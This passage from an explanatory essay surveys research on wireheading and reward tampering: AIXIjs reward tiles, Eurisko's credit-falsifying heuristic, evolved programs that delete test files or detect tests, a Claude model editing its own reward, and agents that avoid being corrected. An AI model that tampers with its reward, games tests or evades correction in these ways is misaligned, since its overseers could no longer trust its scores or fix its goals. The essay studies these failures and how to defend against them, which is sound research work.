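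Ring and Orseau argue for this last result in the case of an ideal agent that already knows how the world will respond to its actions, and they conclude only that this agent won't use the box *consistently*. They expect a learning agent to behave similarly. They present all of these results as statements with supporting arguments, not as theorems.

An agent that seeks surprise can also get stuck without tampering with anything. In *AIXIJS*, Aslanides (2016) simulated several knowledge-seeking agents in a world with a source of noise. Two that sought unpredictable observations fixated on the noise and stopped exploring. Another, which measured how much each observation changed its beliefs, explored normally. Ring and Orseau's agent also looks for what it can't predict, but their worlds are programs with no randomness, so a surprise there always carries information. In a house with a detuned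 television, a similar agent might sit and watch the static.

Ring and Orseau suggest that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for a general artificial intelligence. But such an agent is of little use to someone who wants a clean kitchen, because it would study the dust and remove it only if doing so taught it something. It resists the delusion box because it has a different objective, and the argument provides no way to give the same resistance to an agent that is supposed to clean.

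### A tile that rewrites every reward

AIXIjs, the software that Aslanides wrote for these experiments, runs approximations of AIXI in a web browser. In its wireheading demonstration, an agent searches a small maze for a dispenser, a tile that gives a reward. The maze also contains a blue tile. If the agent steps on it, every reward the agent observes from then on is 9,007,199,254,740,991 (about $9\times10^{15}$). This is JavaScript's largest "safe" integer, the point up to which its ordinary number format can represent every whole number exactly.

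The agent starts by searching the maze for the dispenser, planning six steps ahead. As soon as the blue tile is within six steps, the agent gives up its search and heads straight for the tile. After that, every action earns the same enormous reward, so the agent has no reason to prefer one to another and does nothing useful.

As with the cleaning robot's long shot, a reward this large would make even a tiny chance of success worth taking, but only if the tile is within the planner's six-step horizon. If the tile is seven steps away, the planner doesn't simulate it, so the reward has no effect on its choice. This illustrates premise 3, that something has to find the stimulus. Looking further ahead takes much more computation, because with five possible actions at each step there are 15,625 plans of six steps and almost ten million plans of ten. The planner can sample only a small share of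 them.

Majha and colleagues extended the demonstration with three more kinds of tile, in mazes from 7 by 7 to 20 by 20. One changed the reward function so that every state paid the maximum. Another replaced the agent's observations so that it seemed to be surrounded by gold wherever it went. The last changed the observation function so that every location looked like a dispenser. The simulated agents used all three, though those with limited computing power sometimes missed the opportunity. They took it consistently when their planning horizon was long enough. Majha and colleagues did not simulate tampering with beliefs.

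These results support only limited conclusions. The agent knew the position of everything in the maze except the dispenser, so it didn't have to discover the tile, only plan far enough ahead to reach it. The programmers had also installed the tile as a ready-made switch. Aslanides remarks that wireheading is almost by definition the rational thing for a reward maximiser to do, and the demonstration illustrates his point. It can't show whether an agent would work out how to tamper with its reward signal in a machine not built for that purpose.

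### Eurisko and its best heuristic

Around 1981, one program did find such a way, without any planning. Eurisko, by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, searched for new ideas in fields such as mathematics, circuit design and a war game about fleets of spaceships. It used rules of thumb called *heuristics*, and it could invent and test new ones. Each heuristic had a number called its Worth, from 0 to 1,000.

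Lenat (1983), in *Nature of Heuristics III*, gives a first-hand account of H59, one of the first heuristics that Eurisko invented. Its Worth quickly rose to 999. Lenat was excited, but could not see what the rule was doing that was so good. Close monitoring showed that whenever Eurisko made a new conjecture of high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

H59 got a Worth of 999 by falsifying the record of credit for discoveries. It did not write the value directly or change the scoring program, and the rest of the system worked correctly on false information. The nearest equivalent in the cleaning robot is the photograph over the lens. A range check would not have caught the score, because 999 was a legal value. A person found H59 after wondering why the system's highest-rated rule seemed to do nothing.

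Lenat was part of the evaluator. During the spaceship runs, he reviewed the results about every 12 hours of machine time, threw out rules that seemed invalid and rewarded the ones he understood and liked. A rule that merely looked sensible could have benefited from this review, but H59 got its score from the list of discoverers, not from Lenat's preferences.

The problem was awkward to fix because Eurisko's rules had full access to its code, including any safeguard Lenat might add. Lenat settled on a small layer of protected code that the rest of the system could not modify. In the terms of Majha and colleagues, this layer restored part of the boundary between agent and environment that dualistic models assume.

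### Evolved programs and their tests

Similar things have happened in *genetic programming*, where a computer makes random changes to a population of programs, scores each one with a fitness function, and breeds the next generation from the best. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2020) collected first-hand accounts of surprises from researchers in this field. They chose 32 of about 90 submissions for being striking, so the collection is weak evidence of how common such cases are.

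In one of these cases, the fitness function compared each program's output with the correct output, which the researchers kept in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores, although they were plainly still broken. One program had deleted the files when it ran, so the test had nothing to compare against and gave full marks to that program and all its peers.

Westley Weimer's *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms* (2013) seems to describe the same incident. Weimer helped create GenProg, a tool that repairs faulty software by this method. The tests compared a program's output file with a trusted one, and GenProg's "repair" was to delete the trusted file and output nothing. Weimer is also one of the many co-authors of the 2020 collection, so the two accounts are not independent.

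The deletion raised every program's score, so it gave the program responsible no advantage over its rivals. Selection therefore need not have favoured or refined the trick. A single random change was enough, after which the fitness scores no longer distinguished good programs from bad ones.

In a more dramatic version of the story, evolved code overwrites the fitness score itself. A 2015 post on the blog Slate Star Codex gives a secondhand account of a program that hacked its fitness function and set it to "some absurdly high integer", but says the link has gone missing. Without a source, this is an anecdote, and it may be a garbled memory of a case like the deleted files.

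Other well-documented cases resemble tampering, but the program only triggered a fault that was already there. In Weimer's work on PHP, two pieces of testing software used different rules to decode the signal that a program sends when it stops. GenProg produced a program that always crashed, because the crash registered as a pass. Lehman and colleagues report another case from 1997, when Robert Feldt was evolving software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. Some solutions produced forces too large for the computer to store, so the number rolled over to zero and the simulator gave a perfect score for putting so little stress on the aircraft.

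An experiment by Charles Ofria, also in the 2020 collection, is harder to classify. Ofria wanted to stop a population of self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. At every mutation, the system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and removed the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Copying rates still rose, because the test always used the same inputs and the programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs.

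Ofria then made the test inputs match the normal environment. Programs evolved that did the rate-boosting tasks only some of the time. One that did them half the time had a 50% chance of getting through the test. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates down each family line and removing any program that copied itself faster than its ancestors. The programs had changed only the behavior that the test measured, never the test or its stored results, so the interference came at the very start of the path, before the sensor.

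Before trusting a set of tests, Weimer recommends checking whether an empty program, an infinite loop or a program that always crashes could pass them. These checks would have caught the PHP fault, but they would not have protected the text files. Those files, like Eurisko, needed storage that the programs under test could not write to.

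## Whether the agent would want the false reading

Eurisko's protected code kept the scoring rules out of reach of the heuristics they scored. Everitt and colleagues don't expect this kind of isolation to work indefinitely, because a capable enough agent may find a way around most barriers. An agent with no reason to tamper would be safer.

Suppose the cleaning robot could replace its dust-finding program with one that always returns 100. It predicts that the replacement would give it a perfect score from then on but leave the kitchen dirty. If its goal is a clean kitchen, the higher score gives it no reason to switch, so it leaves the program alone. The most serious objection to the capture argument is that the agent would not choose the stimulus, even if the stimulus exists and the agent could find it.

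### Judging the future by present goals

The objection depends on which evaluator scores the plan. The robot's program gave 95 to the forecast for vacuuming and 70 to the forecast for staying on the charger. Now add the plan of installing the new program and then staying on the charger. The new program would report 100. At the moment of choice, though, the robot is still running the old program, which gives the forecast floor 70. Write $u_{\text{now}}$ for the present evaluator and $u_{\text{later}}$ for the one in place after the plan. A robot that picks the plan with the largest

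$$\sum_{s} P(s \mid a)\,u_{\text{now}}(s)$$

vacuums the kitchen. With $u_{\text{later}}$ in the formula instead, it installs the new program.

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) developed the idea of scoring an agent's model of the world instead of its observations. If $h$ is the agent's history of actions and observations and $M(h)$ is the model it infers from that history, the utility is $u(M(h))$, so an observation can affect the utility only by changing the model. Putting a photograph of a clean floor over the lens does not raise a cleaning robot's utility if its model still includes the dirty floor behind the photograph.

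Hibbard (2013) explains in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* why he doesn't take methamphetamine. His model of the world predicts that addiction would stop him valuing his health and the people close to him. He values them now, so he counts that change as a bad consequence. Everitt and Hutter make a similar point with the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which offers wonderful delusions but makes its user useless to the real world. An agent that plans for reward would enter the machine, but one with a utility function over the world would not.

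Hibbard's example concerns someone who has never taken the drug, so it can't show what the same person would choose after several doses. Some people also become addicts despite knowing roughly what addiction involves.

The defence also needs an accurate world model. Hibbard accepts this but argues that an agent with an inaccurate one will have simpler and more serious problems than wireheading. For example, a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while drying their hair. But a model can be right about floors and furniture and wrong about the camera, and a robot with that model would clean well on most days while still being vulnerable to a false reading.

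The designers have to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model, so they can only describe what they care about and rely on the agent to match that description to the right part of the model.

### When the score is part of the world

Everitt and Hutter turned Hibbard's argument into a short proof. They split each state $s$ into an inner state $\check s$, which covers things like the chessboard or the kitchen floor, and a function $d$, which describes what the agent's sensors do to the reward on its way in. In an honest state, $d$ passes the reward through unchanged. If the utility function depends only on the inner state, then

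$$\sum_{\check s,\,d} P(\check s, d \mid a)\,u(\check s)=\sum_{\check s} P(\check s \mid a)\,u(\check s).$$

The condition of the sensors drops out of the sum, so the agent has no direct reason to change it. A weaker version holds if tampering can change the utility of a state by at most a small $\varepsilon$. The value of any plan is then off by no more than $\varepsilon$.

The proof needs the assumption about inner states. A memory cell is as much a part of the world as a kitchen floor, and a utility function can refer to it. Everitt and Hutter's counterexample is

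$$u(s)=d(u'(s)),$$

where $u'(s)$ is the proper score and $d(u'(s))$ is the score that reaches the agent. This is a perfectly good utility function over states of the world, and its maximum lies in the states where the sensor always delivers 1. An agent with this function foresees that tampering will leave the kitchen dirty, but a dirty kitchen costs it nothing. Goal preservation makes matters worse here, since the agent would also have a reason to stop anyone from giving it a better goal.

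So an agent that cares about the world and keeps its present goals can still want the false reading if the score is part of what it cares about.

### Learning the goal from evidence

Designers often can't write down the right utility function in advance. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, describes an agent that starts with several candidates and learns which is right. The forum post *Value learners & wireheading* explains how it chooses. For each action, the agent considers every possible future history of actions and observations. It weights each history by how likely the action is to produce it, and scores it with the utility functions that would seem right *if that history had happened*. In symbols, the agent maximises

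$$\sum_{h} P(h \mid a)\sum_{u} P(u \mid h)\,u(h).$$

The post's example is a drone that can deliver a sandwich to its owner's home or workplace. Suppose the owner is equally likely to want either, and a correct delivery is worth 1. A drone that guesses has an expected value of 0.5. One that asks first has an expected value close to 1, because it will then know where to go. The formula therefore gives the drone a reason to learn, without anyone adding curiosity as a separate goal.

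However, it can also give the drone a reason to forge the reply. If a message reading "home" counts as evidence no matter who wrote it, and home is nearer, the drone can write the message itself and save a journey. The rule for $P(u \mid h)$ determines whether this benefits the drone. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) studied when agents that learn their values have an incentive to steer what they learn, and gave an example of an "indifferent" agent that avoids the problem.

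Everitt and Hutter build on that work in a scheme they call *value reinforcement learning*. The agent receives a reward, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, but treats it as evidence about the true utility function. It has two sets of beliefs. $B(r \mid s)$ is the probability that it will observe reward $r$ in state $s$, taking any tampering into account. $C(u)$ is the probability that $u$ is the true utility function, and it implies a probability $C(r \mid s)$ that the true utility of state $s$ is $r$. Let $\bar u(s,r)$ be the utility that the agent expects state $s$ to have once it has taken reward $r$ as evidence. The agent picks the action with the largest

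$$\sum_{s} P(s \mid a)\sum_{r} B(r \mid s)\,\bar u(s,r).$$

This scheme does not stop wireheading by itself. After observing reward $r$, the agent keeps only the utility functions that give the state a value of $r$, so its expected utility is $r$ and it ranks actions exactly as an ordinary reward-maximiser does.

In a chess example of the problem, the agent can either reach a neutral position or lose the game, and it has two candidate utility functions.

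| Candidate | Probability | Neutral position | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u_1$ (true) | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| $u_2$ | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

Losing with an unaltered reward sensor has an expected value of −1/3, so the agent should take the neutral position, which is worth 0. But it can also lose on purpose with the sensor fixed at 1. A reward of 1 after a loss is impossible under $u_1$, so the agent would become certain of $u_2$, which values a loss at 1. The agent would therefore rate losing with a rigged sensor as the best plan available, because the false evidence makes an easier goal look correct.

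Everitt and Hutter's remedy is to permit an action only if

$$B(r \mid s)=C(r \mid s)$$

for every reward $r$ and every state $s$ that the action might lead to. With a rigged sensor, the agent predicts a reward of 1 with certainty, whereas its beliefs about utility give that reward a probability of only 1/3 after a loss. The two don't match, so the agent may not rig the sensor.

The constraint works because, by Bayes' rule, the agent's belief in $u$ after reward $r$ is $C(u \mid s,r)=C(u)\,C(r \mid s,u)/C(r \mid s)$. When $B(r \mid s)$ equals $C(r \mid s)$, the two cancel, and adding up over all rewards leaves $C(u)$. The value of a permitted action becomes

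$$\sum_{s} P(s \mid a)\sum_{u} C(u)\,u(s),$$

which no longer contains the reward. The agent can still learn from the reward it receives, but it can't choose an action in order to push its beliefs in a convenient direction. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk in a fridge. Seeing milk should change a person's beliefs, but merely deciding to look should not.

They tested the idea in a toy model with five inner states and four kinds of sensor: honest, inverted, stuck at −3 and stuck at 3. The ordinary reward-maximiser always chose a sensor stuck at 3, the highest reward. Under most settings, the constrained agent's permitted choices were all honest states.

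The scheme's main attraction is that designers don't have to list the forbidden forms of tampering. However, they must supply beliefs about utility that match the agent's reward predictions wherever the sensors are accurate. In the toy model, two states with sensors known to be accurate were enough to work out these beliefs for ten candidate functions, but Everitt and Hutter leave open how to do this in general. Their theorem also covers only a single action followed by a single reward.

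Some tampering can pass the check. A sensor stuck at 0 causes no mismatch in the neutral chess position, because both candidates predict 0 there. The agent has no reason to break its sensor this way, but it could do so by accident, or someone else could do it on the agent's behalf. A harder problem arises if the candidates include the function that values the delivered score. That function matches every reward the agent could observe, whether or not the sensor has been tampered with, so no evidence would rule it out.

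### Reading incentives from a diagram

Everitt and colleagues later developed a way to check whether an agent's design gives it a reason to tamper. They draw the design as a *causal influence diagram*. Squares are the agent's decisions, diamonds are the quantities it tries to maximise, and circles are everything else. A solid arrow from one thing to another means the first can affect the second. A dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it makes that decision.

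An agent might have a reason to influence something if a path of arrows runs from one of its decisions, through that thing, to a diamond. For the cleaning robot, one path runs from vacuuming, through the state of the floor, to the reward. Another runs from rewriting the dust-finding program, through the altered program, to the reward. The designers want the robot to use only the first. If there were no path through the program, the robot would have no reason to alter it.

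A causal diagram can rule out an incentive but cannot prove that one exists, because an arrow shows only that one variable can affect another. If every path from a variable to the reward goes through the agent's own later decisions, the agent's only possible reason to influence that variable is to make it more informative.

The running example is a grid game in which the agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds. Each kind of object has a setting that scores it +1 or −1, and the agent can flip a setting by stepping on a particular tile. At the start, the settings wrongly reward rocks and penalise diamonds. If the agent visits a tile that represents the user, the user corrects both settings.

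An ordinary reward-maximiser flips the diamond setting so that both kinds of object earn +1, then collects everything. The remedy, which Everitt and colleagues trace to Schmidhuber's work on Gödel machines, is to judge simulated futures by the reward function in force at the time of planning. If $\Theta_t$ stands for the settings at time $t$ and $S_t$ for the state, an agent planning at time $k$ replaces

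$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_t)\quad\text{with}\quad\sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_k).$$

Flipping a future setting no longer raises the total directly, but it can still matter indirectly because the agent's later choices will follow the settings in force at that time. The agent's response depends on whether its planning accounts for those later choices.

If it does, the agent foresees that a corrected version of itself would collect diamonds, which its present settings penalise. It therefore avoids the user, leaves the settings alone and collects rocks. This is not wireheading, but it stops the user from correcting the mistaken settings.

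The other version plans as if its present settings would govern all its future choices, so it neither seeks nor avoids a change of settings. In this game it passes the user, receives the correction and collects diamonds. But an agent that is indifferent to such changes has no reason to guard its reward function against accidents. According to Everitt and colleagues, earlier analyses suggest that Q-learning may naturally ignore changes to the reward function. That would not have helped the Q-learning agent in the corrupt-tile experiment, where the reward function stayed the same and the false reading came with the tile.

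Everitt and colleagues also describe agents that welcome correction. One treats the user's settings as evidence about what the user wants, so it visits the user as soon as possible. Another works out which settings the user would have chosen if the agent had followed some fixed, harmless policy, and pursues those. Both may want more information than the user wishes to give, which Everitt and colleagues say could lead to forceful interrogation.

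These conclusions rest on three main assumptions. First, the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. This fails if other people or agents can inspect the function, because the agent might then change it to persuade them that it will cooperate. Second, the function carries no information about how the world will develop. Otherwise, an agent that takes later changes into account might alter it just to learn from the user's reaction. Third, each reward depends on the state of the world and not on the settings, which excludes the counterexample in which the goal is about the score. The conclusions about the indifferent agent require only the first and third.

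Judging plans by the current reward function doesn't solve the problem of false inputs. If the current dust-finding program works from camera images, it will give a photograph of a clean floor the maximum score, so the robot still has a reason to tape one over the lens. Everitt and colleagues therefore combine the method with Hibbard's idea of scoring the agent's beliefs. This brings back the worry that a robot could edit its internal map, so they have the robot judge future plans with its current world model as well as its current reward function.

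The reward function must then read those beliefs correctly. One world model might store 90% confidence in a clean floor as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9). A scoring rule built for the first would reward the robot for believing the floor is dirty if the robot switched to the second. Even with a fixed world model, some unusual belief might get a high score because the rule misreads it. Removing the incentive to tamper does not prevent false readings when an intact evaluator scores a plan.

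### Whether training creates a desire for reward

All of these results assume an agent with a known objective. In practice, developers train a network and find out afterwards what it does. Alex Turner (TurnTrout) argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that training by reward need not produce an agent that wants reward.

Turner calls an agent a *reward optimiser* if it reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. Turner's essay concerns model-free policy-gradient training, in which reward adjusts the network that chooses actions and nobody builds in a planner. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever led to the action, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. Later the robot learns that the button causes these changes. Pressing the button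 itself would make the robot more likely to press it again, but its training has given it no reason to want that. If it now cares about clearing rubbish, it has a reason not to press the button.

Training that selects for high reward does not necessarily produce agents that seek high reward. Turner points out that evolution selected for the spread of genes without producing animals that have this as a goal. Selecting for reward also selects for whatever correlates with it. If an agent gets a reward only for reaching a red object, training favours seeking red objects just as strongly as seeking reward.

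Textbook theorems guarantee that some learning algorithms end up with the policy that earns the most reward, but Turner objects that these guarantees require the agent to try everything. A person whose learning came with such a guarantee would have to cross the world for a sufficiently rewarding drug, and real agents don't explore like that. This helps reconcile Turner's argument with the corrupt-tile experiment, where the agent made so many random moves in a tiny world that it was bound to find the tile.

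A learner that only updates value estimates does not need to want reward for a false reading to capture it. Turner accepts that a robot that hits its reward button while exploring will become more likely to hit it again, and advises keeping the button out of reach until the robot can foresee the effects of pressing it. Turner's argument therefore weakens the case that agents will wirehead deliberately, but a fail-high signal can still capture a learner that comes across it by chance.

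In a later review of the essay, Turner withdrew the argument that a network early in training has no concept of reward, so training cannot strengthen thoughts about reward until other goals are in place. Language models are trained on text about reward before their reinforcement learning begins. They may even learn the idea that clever AI systems pursue reward, and act accordingly. Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that standard training will not produce it spontaneously.

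Turner's evidence is *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead a Claude model step by step towards modifying its own reward function. By Turner's count, the model did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. This supports the claim that tampering is rare even when possible, at least in that setting. It is weaker evidence about motives because, as Turner notes, nobody can yet test reliably why a model took an action, and a model that writes about getting a higher reward may only mean doing well. By his account of training, rewarding those eight attempts would have made similar ones more common, whatever had prompted them.

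Turner has also said that a system would prove him wrong if it were produced by standard reinforcement learning, chose a higher reward signal over task completion more than 70% of the time across varied tasks, and tried to influence the signal itself. A model that writes the expected answers to unit tests into its code would not count, because it exploits the task without trying to influence the signal.

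### Learned desires in agents that plan

Turner's essay treats AIXI as an exception because AIXI is designed to plan for reward. Many proposed agents fall between AIXI and a model-free network, with a built-in planner that uses a *learned* estimate of reward.

In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, divides such an agent into a planner with desires and a simple process that edits those desires. The planner can't use the true reward function to evaluate imagined futures, so it relies on what it has learned to value. When a reward differs from what the planner expected, the editing process changes the value the planner assigns to whatever it was thinking about just before. The agent therefore tends to want things in the world that have come shortly before reward, and only sometimes wants the reward itself.

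The reward signal may get little of the credit, partly because it arrives with the surprise and not before it. Another reason is a rule that Byrnes calls "finders keepers". A learned value changes only while it differs from the reward that arrives. A child who has learned that sweets predict a reward of 1 has no error left to correct. If the child later learns that a brain signal accompanies the sweets, the signal gets no credit, because the sweets already account for the reward. Byrnes expects some agents to develop a *weak* wireheading drive, a wish for more reward, other things being equal. He thinks a *strong* drive, with reward as the only goal, is less likely.

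A fail-high signal weakens this protection. If an agent has learned to expect a reward of 1 and receives 1,000, the prediction error is 999, and whatever came just before gets a large share of the credit.

In *Reward button alignment*, Byrnes considers a case in which designers produce this effect on purpose, with a button that gives the agent a large reward. He argues that a few presses should be enough to make the agent want more if it already understands the world well, can see the button being pressed and has no competing rewards of similar size. Telling the agent about the button would not work, just as people become addicted by taking drugs and not by hearing about them. If the designers hid the button, the agent could not attribute the reward to the press, and it might instead come to value the act that earned the reward, such as sending a good email.

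One reader objected that human addicts often want to stop wanting the drug. Byrnes replied that people have many other drives competing with the drug, whereas designers following his recipe would have removed the agent's other drives first. The outcome is therefore considerably less certain in the more natural case, where an agent with several strong goals comes across such a signal by accident.

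In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Byrnes applies this analysis to a proposal by the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton. They suggest that future agents learn mainly from experience, and that a neural network combine measurements into a reward. For the goal "improve my fitness", the network might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken, and adjust the mixture based on the user's feedback.

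Byrnes's first objection is that an agent could raise these measurements in the wrong way. It could attach the user's step counter to a paint shaker, or force the user to give good feedback. Adjusting the mixture doesn't help if every available mixture has a flaw of this kind.

His second objection is that the learned value estimate may differ from the reward function, and the planner follows the estimate. For example, some people never take an addictive drug because they value it negatively in advance, even though it would produce a large reward. Some go further and take naltrexone, which blocks the rewarding effect of opioids, in effect editing their own reward function to match their values. Hibbard's defence therefore poses a risk to designers, because an agent that can refuse a false reward for the sake of its present goals can also refuse a *correct* one, and may disable the signal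 they use to correct it.

The two objections apply to different agents. An agent that has come to value a high step count would want to use the paint shaker, while one that has come to value the user's walks would leave the counter where it is. Byrnes's own account of learning allows for either agent. He thinks the two kinds of error are very unlikely to cancel out, but we can't tell from his argument which one a particular agent would make.

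### Which agents would seek the signal

The table shows how each type of agent would respond to a fail-high signal that it could foresee, and how the signal might capture it otherwise.

| Agent | Response to a foreseen signal | Other routes to capture |
|---|---|---|
| Planner that maximises forecast reward, such as AIXI | Seeks it | None needed |
| Agent whose utility function values the delivered score | Seeks it | None needed |
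| Value learner that accepts forged evidence | Seeks it when this makes an easier goal look right | None needed |
| Agent whose utility function covers only the outside world | Avoids it if pursuing it would cost real progress | A world model that is wrong about the sensor, or an error in the utility function |
| Value learner with the consistency constraint | Avoids tampering that fails the check | Accidental tampering that passes the check, or tampering by someone else |
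| Planner that uses its present reward function and foresees later changes | Avoids altering the function, but also resists correction | False inputs, unless it scores beliefs correctly |
| Planner that uses its present reward function and ignores later changes | Has no reason to alter the function or protect it | False inputs, or an accidental change to the function |
| Model-free learner | Usually has no reason to seek it, on Turner's account | Meeting the signal by chance during training |
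| Planner with a learned value estimate | Depends on what earlier rewards taught it to value | A few accidental experiences of the signal |

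## Inputs that make an unaltered evaluator report an extreme value

A robot that judges plans with its present evaluator has no reason to replace that evaluator, but this protects the kitchen only if the evaluator scores the plans correctly. Some descriptions of a plan's result might make the evaluator output an enormous number by mistake. The carpet pattern had to be on a real floor to fool the dust-finding program, but a description of the carpet could be enough to fool a planner's evaluator. The robot would then choose the plan without having altered anything.

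### A description that returns 999,999,999

Chantiel, a user of the discussion forum LessWrong, gave an example caused by a hardware fault. Suppose the designers have a correct mathematical formula for what they want and implement it without mistakes. The code still runs on a physical computer, where certain patterns of activity can corrupt data that the program has no instruction to change. Chantiel imagined a description of a possible world that triggers such a fault when the computer processes it, making the utility function return 999,999,999.

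Chantiel wrote the planner as a short loop that computes the utility of the world each possible plan would produce and returns the plan with the highest utility. If one plan sets off the fault and gets an extremely high score, while every other plan scores between 0 and 1, the loop returns the plan that set off the fault. The agent then tries to bring about the world that plan would produce, which might contain nothing that anyone wants.

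Vladimir Nesov, another LessWrong user, first gave the standard reply that an agent has no motive to change its utility function. Chantiel answered that the agent does not change it. The fault can leave the code intact, and another copy of the function on similar hardware would return the same number for the same description.

Nesov then asked whether the agent would prefer world X, where it uses the faulty implementation, or world Y, where it uses a sound one. Chantiel thought it might well prefer X, since an agent with a sound implementation would never pursue W, the world that triggers the fault and receives an enormous score. But Nesov pointed out that the faulty implementation is wrong only about W. It scores X and Y exactly as the specification does, and the specification gives a low score to a world where a hardware fault sends the agent after an arbitrary goal. So the agent should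 prefer Y and want to repair itself.

Chantiel accepted this for an agent that has not yet found W. The two then disagreed about timing. To be safe, the agent has to consider that there might be a fault, and fix it, before its search reaches W. After that, W has the highest score the agent has ever seen, and repairing the fault would mean giving up that score.

Nesov thought the agent would have plenty of time to repair its faults. A natural fault usually crashes the whole system or breaks something unimportant, so the agent would be very unlikely to find an input that produces a precise and useful false score unless it was looking for one, and it has no wish to. Chantiel replied that greater intelligence speeds up the search for W as well as the repair. A person would suspect that their hardware has faults long before finding the exact input that exploits one. A machine that is very good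 at narrow technical searches might find the input first, perhaps while planning its first action.

A third participant objected that an ordinary optimiser would never find W, because it calls the function and receives the result but has no access to the underlying hardware. It would find such a flaw only if someone designed it to search for one. Chantiel knew of no planning method that avoids passing the vulnerable function to the search, and saw no easy way to add one. If the agent used its planner to choose a safer function, the planner would have to score the candidates with the faulty function.

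### When the repair comes first

Nesov is right about what the agent would prefer, but that preference affects its behaviour only if the agent considers the relevant plan. The fault is also triggered by a particular description of a world, and the same world can be described in several ways. The evaluator gives a low score to a brief description, such as "a hardware fault makes me do something arbitrary", but gives 999,999,999 to a detailed description of the same future. Nesov's conclusion therefore holds for an agent that checks the brief description first and acts on the result, but an agent that ranks detailed descriptions and picks the highest-scoring one will behave as Chantiel concludes.

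The risk also depends on how the agent searches. Chantiel's loop examines every plan, so it is certain to find W if W is on the list. A practical planner examines only a tiny sample. If one description in $10^{30}$ triggers the fault, a planner that tries a trillion at random has about one chance in $10^{18}$ of finding it. Scores would not guide the planner toward W either, because the descriptions next to W would have ordinary scores. Nesov and the third participant are therefore right that the danger is remote for a planner of this kind. It becomes serious if the planner can reason in detail about its own hardware and treats a high output as its target.

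Nesov also described engineering remedies, in which designers add checks for corrupted data, or build several versions of the same program with different low-level choices and compare their outputs. Suppose there are three versions, each wrong about one description in a million, and the planner uses the middle of their three scores. A false score gets through only if at least two versions are wrong about the same description. If their faults are independent, this happens about three times in a trillion. A search through a million random plans would produce one false score on average with a single version, but with three versions the chance of any false score is about three in a million. Even with three versions, a search through a trillion plans would be likely to produce a few.

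These remedies keep the implementation close to the specification, so all three versions would reproduce any mistake in the specification.

### Why a planner finds the errors of a learned evaluator

Hardware is probably the designers' smallest concern. They have no formula for a pleasant home, so they would train a network on examples, and the specification would exist only in their heads. If the network has learned to give a certain carpet a very high score, a second copy will give it the same score. Nesov's argument for self-repair is also much weaker here, because the agent has no formula to compare the network with, and the network is its own best account of what is good.

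A learned evaluator's errors are easier to find, too. Its output usually changes gradually as the input changes, so a planner can start from an ordinary plan, make small alterations and keep those that raise the score. Some of these alterations will improve the plan and others will increase the evaluator's error, but the planner cannot tell which from the score. Beren Millidge, in a post for the AI safety company Conjecture, describes a planner as in effect an adversary to its own reward model, because reaching unfamiliar inputs where the model wrongly predicts high reward is often easier than doing the task. Millidge adds that a learned world model has the same weakness. Even with a perfect evaluator, the planner will choose badly if it finds an action whose results the world model wrongly forecasts as very good.

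Not everyone accepts that an agent would attack its own evaluator. The user who started one LessWrong thread understood why a public chatbot has to withstand hostile inputs, since some of its millions of users are trying to break it. But the user argued that if an AI system is itself trying to break its safety properties, its designers have already made a serious mistake. This raises the question of where the pressure on an evaluator would come from if nobody were attacking the system.

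The respondent mainly attributed such inputs to planning. In the agent described, one network suggests actions, a world model predicts their results and a value network scores those results. A tree search uses all three to pick the action with the best expected score. The search will favour any plan that the value network overrates, even though no part of the agent is malicious. By the same reasoning, a language model that only predicts text has no planner to search for such inputs, so the main concern is outside users.

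A critic replied that sensible agents do not plan this way. Suppose training has given an agent a good concept of diamonds, with one flaw: it also counts certain cheap fakes. The critic argued that an agent that wants diamonds will study geology or visit jewellers, because these activities lead to diamonds, and that it has no reason to look for flaws in its own concept. The respondent, who called the fakes "Liemonds", thought that an intelligent agent would come up with them anyway, as an excellent way to get what it apparently values. For example, people who want to save lives have thought of freezing heads so that the minds can be uploaded later, which is far from any situation in which they learned to care about saving lives.

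The two agreed about at least one design. It considers possible histories $h$ of the world and samples one with probability

$$P(h)=\frac{e^{U(h)/T}}{\sum_{h'}e^{U(h')/T}},$$

then takes whatever action occurs in that history. $U$ is the evaluator's score and $T$ is a small number that sets how strongly the agent favours high scores. With $T = 0.01$, a history that scores 1 is about 20 times as likely as one that scores 0.97. One that scores 999,999,999 is practically certain. The critic accepted that $U$ would have to be robust in such an agent, but regarded the design itself as the mistake.

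They did not settle the case of an agent whose critic network trains a separate actor. The actor learns only from situations it encounters in training, so it may never learn to seek a false maximum outside them. But training also passes some of the critic's errors to the actor. If the critic overrates blue diamonds, the actor may learn to seek blue things and later pursue a bucket of blue paint. The respondent saw no reason to expect the actor's errors to cancel the critic's exactly. That seems right, though it doesn't show that the actor will search for the critic's worst errors as a planner would.

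In *Superintelligence and wireheading*, Armstrong argues that the danger comes from improving a single module. Designers give each module an implicit purpose, but its code may optimize for something slightly different. D, the deciding module, is meant to pick the action that V rates highest. If D becomes very good at predicting V's ratings, it may start choosing actions only for their ratings. It could ask S for more and more hypothetical plans until V overrates one. Armstrong also suggests that D might act to secure high *future* ratings, and that the other modules might try to get the agent more resources for their own calculations.

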